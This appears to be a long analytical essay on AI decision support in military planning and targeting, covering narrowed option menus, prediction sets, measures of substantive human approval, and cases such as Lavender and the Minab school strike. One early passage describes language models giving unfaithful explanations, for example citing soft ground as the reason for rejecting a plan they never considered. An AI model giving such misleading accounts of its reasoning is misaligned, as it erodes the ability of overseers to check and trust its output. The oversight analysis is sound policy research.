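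A model's stated reason can be sound even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it did not drive the model's choice. If a model justifies a route by the strength of a bridge, an engineer can check the bridge, whatever made the model choose the route. People also give unfaithful reasons, as the officers in Fallesen's experiment may have done. Faithfulness matters more when a model explains why it left out an option. A model asked why it left out a southern attack may write that the ground was too soft, although it never considered one. The engineer can test the ground, but the commander still won't know what else the model failed to consider.

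Fluent explanations also discourage people from checking them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without closely examining their accuracy or logic. It therefore proposes giving supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low.

One safeguard is to use the language model only as a translator. In the program by Fouilhé and colleagues, the model turns the user's question into formal terms, a separate algorithm works out which goals conflict, and the model puts the result into words. The model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. The researchers did not measure how accurately it summarised the answers, so it could still misstate a correct result.

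### Tests with military users

Few researchers have tested explanations on military users, and fewer still on planners. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who ran the West Point experiment, describe even the broader behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. The term "explainable AI" came from a US Army system for training commanders. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), soldiers on a course for infantry captains used the system's log files to review why simulated platoons had acted as they did. The developers judged the explanations from comments made after the course and did not compare them with an alternative. *Explainable agency* (2024) asked 123 online participants to rate pairs of explanations, and repeated the maritime part with only five people who had a defence background.

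In the largest military test, *Black Box Warfare*, participants decided whether to approve strikes, not which plan to choose. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanatory features reduced aversion to the software and led to more thoughtful evaluations of its advice. A reader of the paper comments there that these features were source data for each strike. Such data can help an officer check a proposed target but cannot show which targets the system passed over.

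*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to planning. Participants directed a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to protect a site from intruders and attacks. In half the trials, an assistant suggested the next step and gave its reasons on request. One language model wrote the overall plan, another turned it into next steps, and a third answered questions using the output of the other two. The model that explained the plan had therefore not composed it, and users never saw the full plan directly.

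The suggestions were credible, but the assistant did not measurably improve how well or how quickly participants dealt with threats. They used it little and found it distracting, especially when they were busy. All ten participants worked for CAE, the company that built the simulation, and none reported military experience. A test this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and experienced officers might ask better questions. Still, the results suggest that explanations available only on request are of little use to people who are too busy to ask for them.

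Future tests should separately count how often people accept a correction they need and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who monitor drones for cyber-attacks, measures both by recording their decisions before and after they see the AI's explanation. For menus of plans, researchers would also need to count how many officers ask for a strong plan that has been left out. They could exclude the plan with a questionable time limit, explain the remaining plans to some officers and the limit to others, and compare the two groups.

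## Evidence that a shorter menu can improve decisions

A short menu does harm when it leaves out a good plan, but it can also help by leaving out bad ones, because people don't always choose the best plan in front of them. The loss from plans missing from the menu is therefore only one part of the total shortfall in a decision:

shortfall = loss from missing plans + [V(best plan on the menu) − V(plan chosen)]

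Shortening the menu can only increase the first part, but it may reduce the second part by more than it increases the first. Suppose the best feasible plan is worth 90 and a commander choosing from the full list picks one worth 75. If the best plan on a shorter menu is worth 85, the decision improves as long as the commander picks a plan worth more than 75. Experiments with thousands of people have found gains of this kind.

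### Fighting a wildfire with fewer moves

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 1,600 people recruited online played a game where fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

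The researchers trained an AI agent on 150,000 games to estimate how well each possible move would turn out. Its estimates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determine which fires the player may choose. The program always offers the top move, and it adds every other move that satisfies:

move's score + small random boost ≥ top score − ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) controls how much choice the player has. At 1 the player may choose any burning tile, and near 0 usually only the agent's top move is left. If four moves score 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0, then, ignoring the random boost, the menu contains the first two when ε is 0.1 and the first three when it is 0.2. The menu is therefore longer when several moves are nearly as good as the best than when one stands out. The random boost makes average results change smoothly with ε, which helps a search algorithm find the best setting in fewer games.

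At the best setting, around 0.1, players with the menu scored 29.65% better on average than people free to choose any fire, and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. The score drops by one point for each tile that catches fire, so these percentages are roughly reductions in forest lost. If an unaided player would lose 50 tiles, a player with the menu would lose about 35 and the agent about 36.

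On these figures, the agent alone would deliver about 94% of the improvement over unaided play. The remaining 6% is small, but it counts against the claim that a narrow menu leaves human judgment with nothing to add. Players who always took the top move would only have matched the agent, and players who picked arbitrarily would probably have done worse, since the agent rated the other moves lower. The players' judgment apparently corrected some of the agent's mistakes, even though the agent had the same information about the fire.

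The 2.31% gain is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried about 40 settings and reported the best, much as the Air Force reported its best tool in DASH-3. But several other settings also beat the agent, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A comparison with random picks from the same menus would have shown more directly how much the players contributed.

According to Straitouri and colleagues, the design ensures that people using the program do at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone. This is plausible because the settings range from almost no freedom to complete freedom, so a well-tuned program can rely on whichever works better. Finding the right setting requires enough comparable games.

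### Choosing from a statistically guaranteed set

The wildfire program grew out of research on classification, such as naming the object in a picture. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Researchers usually build it with conformal prediction. They run a classifier on pictures with known answers and give each picture a score of 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the right answer. With 120 pictures and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 109th lowest score. For a new picture, they score each possible answer the same way and list those that score no higher than the cut-off. The list may have one answer for an easy picture and five for a blurred one. The 90% is an average over many similar pictures and may not hold for each one.

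Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring people to choose from such a set, and tested the idea in simulation. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested it on 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 distorted pictures into 16 categories. The participants were ordinary online recruits, although the paper calls them experts. On their own they got 76.0% right, while the classifier got 84.8%. When the set contained the right answer, people did better with shorter sets, except on easy pictures.

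One version of the program made people choose from the set, and another added an "Other" option that let them pick any category. The strict version gave higher accuracy across all competitive settings. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, in the freer version, people found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of those wrong answers were probably also in the set, and the strict version allows such mistakes too. Still, the strict version's higher accuracy suggests that people were poor at judging when to overrule the program.

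The strict version can lead people to make mistakes they would not have made on their own, and average accuracy does not show this harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) found some of this harm at every setting that restricted people's choice. The most accurate settings caused it in more than 1% of cases.

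Suppose an officer would get 76 of 100 decisions right unaided. A menu prevents 15 of the officer's mistakes but removes the right answer from 3 decisions the officer would have got right, so the total rises to 88. This is a gain if all mistakes are equally harmful, but a loss if each of the 3 new mistakes does more than five times as much damage as each of the 15 prevented. Straitouri and colleagues treat all mistakes as equally harmful and acknowledge this as a limitation.

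Their method uses people's unaided answers to estimate the harm before anyone uses the program. A headquarters could do the same by having commanders sketch plans before seeing a menu, then checking how many of the good plans the menu would have excluded. The estimate assumes that removing wrong answers never turns a right choice into a wrong one, which nobody can verify directly. This assumption could fail because of the decoy effect, for example, in which removing a poor option changes which of the others people prefer.

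Prediction sets can also help people who are free to ignore them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave some participants a list of three answers and others a prediction set whose length varied with the classifier's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. People with the varying lists, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, were more accurate in all three tasks, which involved recognising objects, emotions in online comments, and types of name in a sentence.

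A list of options that varies in length shows the user how sure the program is. Planning software that always offers three plans, as in CSBA's wargames, does not show the commander this. It could offer two plans when the others rate much lower and six when it can barely tell the plans apart. It is less clear how the commander should use the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined, and asks how the design should allow for experts who know things the model does not.

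### Whether people can have too many options

Research on shoppers offers weaker support for short menus. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. Of the customers who saw 6 jams, 30% later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. Psychologists call it choice overload when extra options make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice.

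The effect is not reliable. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of practically zero. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket and found no overload. Results varied widely between experiments, and published articles were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished ones. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from having more options, which suggests that experienced commanders may need short menus less than novices do.

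Some of the experiments in that review are closer to a commander's situation. When people chose among pencils, a larger selection reduced satisfaction if the descriptions covered six attributes, but not if they covered one. Military plans also differ on many attributes. In an experiment with chocolates, 30 options produced strong overload under time pressure and almost none without it, but only 21 people took part in each condition.

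In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and found a significant overall effect of choice overload once they allowed for differences between experiments. They identified four conditions that matter: the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve.

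*A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) describes research on choice overload as inconclusive and criticises the usual test, which finds overload only if people choose a default more often when they have more options. People who choose sensibly should choose the default less often as attractive options are added, so the test can miss overload unless it is extreme.

Most of these experiments measured satisfaction or willingness to choose, and few measured whether people chose well. The small selections averaged seven options. The experiments therefore give some reason not to show an air battle manager 300 solutions to one problem, but no reason to prefer three plans to seven.

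### From the game to a battlefield

The wildfire players were amateurs, and the agent was much better at the game. If the chooser were better than the program, the best setting would leave nearly every option open. Lists can still help professionals. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which doctors and nurses using a Google tool for identifying skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. But the right length for a commander's menu depends on how good the commander and the program are at the particular task.

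Finding that length takes a lot of practice data. The researchers created 400 games for each value of ε, all with the same rules, and even then the advantage over the agent was only about 2%. No army fights hundreds of comparable battles for each value; simulations could supply them, but the chosen value would be fitted to the simulator, including its errors. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy and call for tests on real tasks.

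The picture experiment also had known correct answers, which a battle lacks because nobody sees how the unused plans would have turned out. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to cases where the outcome depends on the action taken. Applying this extension to command would still require evidence about how different plans perform in similar situations.

An enemy, unlike a fire, may also learn what the software tends to recommend. Suppose a northern attack has a 60% chance of success and a southern one 50%, but the enemy can prepare for one of them and cut its chance to 20%. A program that ignores this might offer only the northern attack. An enemy who expects that will prepare in the north, and the attack will have only a 20% chance. A commander who has both plans, and unpredictably chooses the northern one three times in seven, succeeds about 37% of the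 time wherever the enemy prepares. The lower-scoring plan is worth keeping because it makes the commander harder to predict.

Developers could partly solve this problem by scoring plans against an enemy who adapts. The guarantee behind prediction sets is harder to preserve, because it holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and an enemy has strong reason to make them different.

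### Better results and more authorship

The wildfire experiment does not test the value premise, because the researchers trained the agent on the same goal they gave the players, saving as many tiles as possible. Suppose only the move scoring 0.85 in the four-move example would protect a hospital. With ε at 0.1, the player cannot choose it. Further tuning would not reveal the problem, because the hospital counts as one tile in the score, like any other. A menu can therefore produce excellent scores while excluding the option many people would consider right.

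Authorship, meaning how far the outcome reflects the person's own judgment, is therefore separate from the quality of the outcome, so an experiment that finds better outcomes has not shown that people decided more of what happened. Players who could choose any fire had the most authorship but much worse results. The menu improved results while removing many of their choices.

In command, outcomes should usually matter more than authorship when everyone agrees on the aim and the score measures it well. Troops gain nothing from a commander's freedom to choose a route that will get more of them killed. Authorship matters more when the aim is in dispute. Somebody has to decide how much forest the hospital is worth, and armed forces give such decisions to a commander who must answer for them. Authorship is also a safeguard. A missing answer in the picture experiment led to one wrong label, but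 a commander offered only unlawful or disastrous plans must be able to refuse them all.

An army could try to keep both benefits by requiring commanders to choose from the menu on questions of estimation, such as which route is faster, and letting them go outside it when they disagree with the program's aims. The picture experiment gives some support for the first part of that rule, at least where the program estimates better than the person. But the two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart, because an officer who thinks a route is too dangerous may be disputing the estimate of losses, the number of losses worth accepting, or both.

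## When approval is more than a rubber stamp

A commander's right to reject all the plans a machine offers is no safeguard if the commander cannot tell a bad plan from a good one. Armed forces usually describe their safeguard as human approval, but a commander can give the same approval after an hour's scrutiny or after none. Researchers in law, philosophy and technology have tried to define what makes approval more than a rubber stamp, mostly in settings other than military planning.

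### What the approver is there to do

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under "tracing", at least one of those people must understand what the system can do and why others may hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A well-briefed officer who sets the system's limits a week earlier may satisfy tracing, but approval from someone who does not understand the system does not help to satisfy it.

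In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person in an automated process can play, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and answering for the result. They criticize lawmakers for often requiring a human without deciding which role they want that person to play. The choice matters because a person needs a lot of expertise to correct a process's errors but none to slow it down. A commander choosing among machine-generated plans has to catch errors, weigh values and answer for the outcome.

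Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposes that agencies be required to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human takes the blame when oversight fails, which protects the reputation of the technology. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention fell on the operators more than on the design of their systems. A commander who must approve plans without any means of judging them is in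 the same position.

### Six conditions and the objections to them

This literature suggests six conditions for substantive approval: time, independent information, competence, power to refuse or re-task without penalty, access to what the program excluded, and judgment that changes outcomes.

Time is the easiest to measure, but a fixed minimum review time would be too long for some decisions and too short for others. The fire officers whom Klein and colleagues interviewed made most of their decisions in under a minute, while even an hour doesn't help a commander who has nothing to check. It would be better to add up the time needed for the checks that the approver has to make. If a plan needs five two-minute checks, an approver with four minutes must skip three.

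Information is independent if it does not come from the program under review. An approver who sees only the program's display can check whether the plan follows from the data, but not whether the data are right. A second source is enough if it does not share the program's mistakes. It need not be completely independent, and one objection to requiring that is that it would rule out staff work, since no commander gathers facts personally. If two sources are each wrong on 5% of targets and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same target 0.25% of the time. If the second source copied its entries from the first, that figure rises to 5%.

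An approver can be useful without being the better planner, as the amateurs in the wildfire game showed, so it is reasonable to require competence even where the program plans better than any officer. The approver mainly needs to know where this kind of program tends to fail and to recognise such a case. That knowledge will fade in officers who never plan by hand.

No army can make refusing a plan free of consequences, because delay may lead to deaths whoever is to blame, and an officer with complete immunity would have less reason to refuse carefully. A headquarters can, however, treat mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals alike. If it investigates every rejected plan that would have worked but few approved plans that failed, its commanders will learn to approve.

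A commander cannot read thousands of discarded plans but can look at a few chosen at random. If one discarded plan in ten is better than any the program presents, a commander who looks at five a day has a 41% chance of seeing a better one on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. If only one in a hundred is better, the chance within a week is about 30%. Sampling will therefore expose a program that regularly discards good plans, but probably not one that does so occasionally.

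A commander's agreement with the program can still be substantive if the commander would have stopped a bad plan, even though agreement seems to fail the condition that judgment changes outcomes. The other conditions mostly help ensure that the commander would stop a bad plan.

To stop a bad plan, an approver needs time to examine it, evidence that reveals the flaw, the skill to recognise it and the willingness to refuse. If each of these is present nine times in ten, independently of the others, the approver stops about 66% of bad plans (0.9⁴). If the evidence reveals the flaw only two times in ten, the approver stops about 15%, and improving the other three conditions could not raise that above 20%.

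### Why refusal rates prove little

Armed forces could easily count how often commanders refuse a machine's plans, and a low figure would look like rubber-stamping. But very different reviewers can have the same refusal rate. Suppose 5% of plans are bad, and a reviewer catches 60% of them but also wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones:

refusal rate = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.75%

Someone who never reads the plans and refuses 7.75% of them at random has the same rate. Over 10,000 plans, the results would be:

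| | Skilled reviewer | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans refused | 300 | 39 |
| Good plans refused | 475 | 736 |
| All refusals | 775 | 775 |
| Bad plans approved | 200 | 461 |

Even the skilled reviewer refuses more good plans than bad ones, because good plans are much more common. A superior who looked only at the refusals would find that 61% were mistakes and might tell the reviewer to trust the software more.

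A low refusal rate is just as ambiguous. If 1% of plans are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses 1%, but a careless reviewer might too. A commander choosing among three plans may also reject a bad one by picking another, and that rejection isn't counted as a refusal. Setting a target for refusals would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by refusing plans regardless of their quality.

### Better measures

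Seeding errors is a more direct test. Staff insert plans with known flaws among the real ones, or leave a strong plan off the menu, and record how many of these faults the approver catches. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. The staff must also count the sound plans that the approver refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches every flaw. Subtracting the percentage of sound plans refused from the percentage of faults caught gives a simple score. The skilled reviewer above scores 60 − 5 = 55 points, and the random one scores zero.

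Seeding has problems too. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Frequent seeds would keep approvers alert, but they would also make approvers look better than they are when bad plans are rare. Rare seeds give a more realistic result but less data. If an approver catches 12 out of 20 seeds, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Seeds also test only for flaws that somebody thought of. Finally, the software must make it impossible to send out a seeded plan as an order.

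In blind re-planning, a second officer receives the same situation without the menu and writes a plan. Judges then compare it with the approved plan without knowing which is which. This takes none of the commander's time, unlike asking the commander to sketch a plan first, and a headquarters could do it the following week for one decision in fifty. It shows whether the menu and its approver together did better than an unaided planner. To isolate the approver's contribution, several commanders could choose from the same menu, with the ranking shuffled for each. Their approval adds little if they pick whatever is on top, but if they choose the same plan wherever it appears, they are probably judging it on its merits.

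CSIS write that the Pentagon's Maven system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Their explainer supports the claim about speed with figures for speed and staffing, but gives no figures for the errors that human reviewers catch or miss.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. According to the report, the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the names were wrong.

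The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria.

Later reporting also disputes the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and write that the early accounts of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected a decision by human commanders about how much confidence in an identification was enough.

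None of these accounts is conclusive. The first relied on anonymous officers, the army has an obvious interest in its denial, and Kahn and colleagues deal with the matter in a footnote. The accounts may also describe different things. The 20 seconds one officer described could have been one step in a longer process, or a practice that other units did not share. The system's logs could show how long people spent on each name, but the army has not published them.

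If the officer's description is accurate, the content of the check was a problem as well as the shortage of time. Confirming that a target is male catches only errors in which the software has marked a woman, so the check would miss nearly every man it had wrongly marked, however long it took. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people exercised their judgment mainly when they chose the level of confidence. That choice could be substantive, but it would not have been a judgment about any particular person.

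### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to CSIS. The time available to review each target depended on the number of approvers, so the total alone does not prove, as critics often claim, that nobody could have reviewed them properly. One approver working around the clock would have had 1.4 minutes per target. Twenty approvers, as many as in the targeting cell in the Army exercises CSIS describes, would have had 29 minutes per target if they all worked around the clock, or about 14 minutes if they worked in two shifts.

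The number of people who approved the strikes is not public, so the number of strikes alone cannot show whether approval was a rubber stamp. The reviews could also have taken place before the day of the strikes. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and that military lawyers examine it. People normally review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

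The pace also fell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. With twenty approvers, that would allow 84 minutes per target. But more of the later targets were probably newly found, and those would not have had years of preparation behind them.

Accounts of the software's role also differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

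### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The school stood beside or within a Revolutionary Guards compound.

Reports on the early military inquiry point to outdated information. Gizmodo, summarising The New York Times, writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human. The Decoder, summarising a later Los Angeles Times report, describes two central failures: someone missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

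Albergotti goes further. He blames people rather than AI, and argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake because an internet search would have turned up the school. But his sources were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and he could not establish whether anyone had requested a computer-vision check of the site. RUSI also attributes the strike to human error, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped to track or model the target or choose weapons for it. RUSI infers this from how the campaign worked rather than from evidence about this strike.

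Officials have disclosed even less. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the inquiry had been with a military command for months, and that leaders had delayed ordering the usual intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings that same week, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reported that in mid-October officials were holding back a nearly finished report until at least after the 3 November elections.

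The reported evidence therefore supports bad data and human mistakes as the cause. It does not show that software chose the school, but it also does not rule out that software moved an old entry up the list or made a second check less likely. A program that ranks targets from a database will rank a school as a barracks if the database lists it as one.

The Minab strike also suggests that giving reviewers enough time is not sufficient. Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. A reviewer with 29 minutes but only the database entry might well have approved the strike.

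A bill before the House would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help when the AI makes the mistake. At Minab, however, the bad entry apparently came from people at an agency, so checking a program's recommendation against that agency's list would have made the entry look correct. A recent photograph would have been a better check, even if software had analysed it.

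### What Congress heard and what the Pentagon answers

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told its members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Mysyshyn doubted a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and act before it did harm. She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

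Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster kill chains make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted people to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails and whether investigators can audit it. He pointed out that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output. This makes an approver's job harder, because a program that handled one case well may fail on another that looks almost the same.

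These concerns are reasonable, but the witnesses offered no measurements of how well approvers perform. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

The Pentagon says that commanders decide, and it repeated this when it announced Agent Network. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, according to CNN. His statement is about who decides, so it is compatible with Mysyshyn's point about how well they can do it. The retired general David Deptula, quoted by Task & Purpose, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Under that distinction, a system would still formally count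 as support even if the person approving its output caught no errors.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Senate committee has voted to write that standard into law, and a House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, who co-wrote the mosaic warfare report, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House measure would be a "big change". It would apply a rule made for weapons to software that generates options for commanders. Meanwhile, President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Planting errors in the options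 and measuring the share that commanders catch would give inspectors a way to check whether the level of human judgment is "appropriate".

### Sending the task back

Under the mosaic procedure, a commander who dislikes every plan must change the task order and run the software again. This keeps the decision with the commander and leaves a record of what they wanted changed. But it reduces tempo, the speed of operations relative to the enemy's.

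The average added delay may be small. Suppose a review takes 5 minutes and re-tasking a refused plan adds 15. A reviewer who refuses 7.75% of plans needs an average of 6.2 minutes per plan, about a quarter more than one who approves everything. However, only the refused plans are delayed by re-tasking, and for some of them 15 minutes means losing the target. The skilled reviewer in the table delays 475 good plans to stop 300 bad ones. If every redraft is sound, this is worthwhile as long as stopping one bad plan matters more than delaying about 1.6 good ones.

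That condition is easy to meet when a bad plan would kill civilians and the target is a building. The target at Minab was chosen in advance, and the buildings were not going to move. Leaving one compound out of the first wave might have let people or equipment escape, but it would have given someone a day to compare photographs. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait, because a 15-minute delay would leave it with no defence.

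Re-tasking is also better suited to correcting errors in the order than errors in the program. A commander who finds a plan too risky can lower the tolerated risk and get a more cautious one. But if the simulator or the target database is wrong, the second menu will probably contain the same error. Re-tasking is a sound main safeguard for planning that takes hours, if commanders can also send a suspect plan to people who do not use the same data.

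### Approving rules in advance

Commanders can also exercise judgment earlier, by approving the rules the software must follow. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points to automated air defences, which complete engagements without human intervention but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments must remain human.

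Advance approval has strengths. Officers and lawyers can spend a week debating how much risk to civilians a faster strike justifies, and can test a proposed rule on old cases to see which plans it would have removed. Such tests provide evidence similar to what Green would demand before an agency uses an algorithm. Advance approval also applies human judgment to the limits and weights that determine which options commanders see, which is where planning software eliminates the most options.

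But one mistaken rule can affect thousands of plans. By the figures in +972 Magazine, accepting a 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean wrongly marking about 3,700 people. Whoever accepted that rate made a far larger decision than any officer who later approved a single strike, and made it without seeing any of those people's files. The conditions for substantive approval therefore apply to rules too, and rule-makers should have to meet them with more care because they have more time.

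Fixed rules also can't settle questions whose answers depend on current politics. Summers describes how, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a town against the troops who need its help.

The two kinds of approval can be used together. Rules can set the limits that people can state in advance and specify when a case must go back to a person. For example, a rule might block any strike on a fixed target until someone has compared its file with a recent image. For most targets, the check would take a few minutes and change nothing. At Minab, it would probably have revealed the new walls and separate entrance already visible in satellite images.
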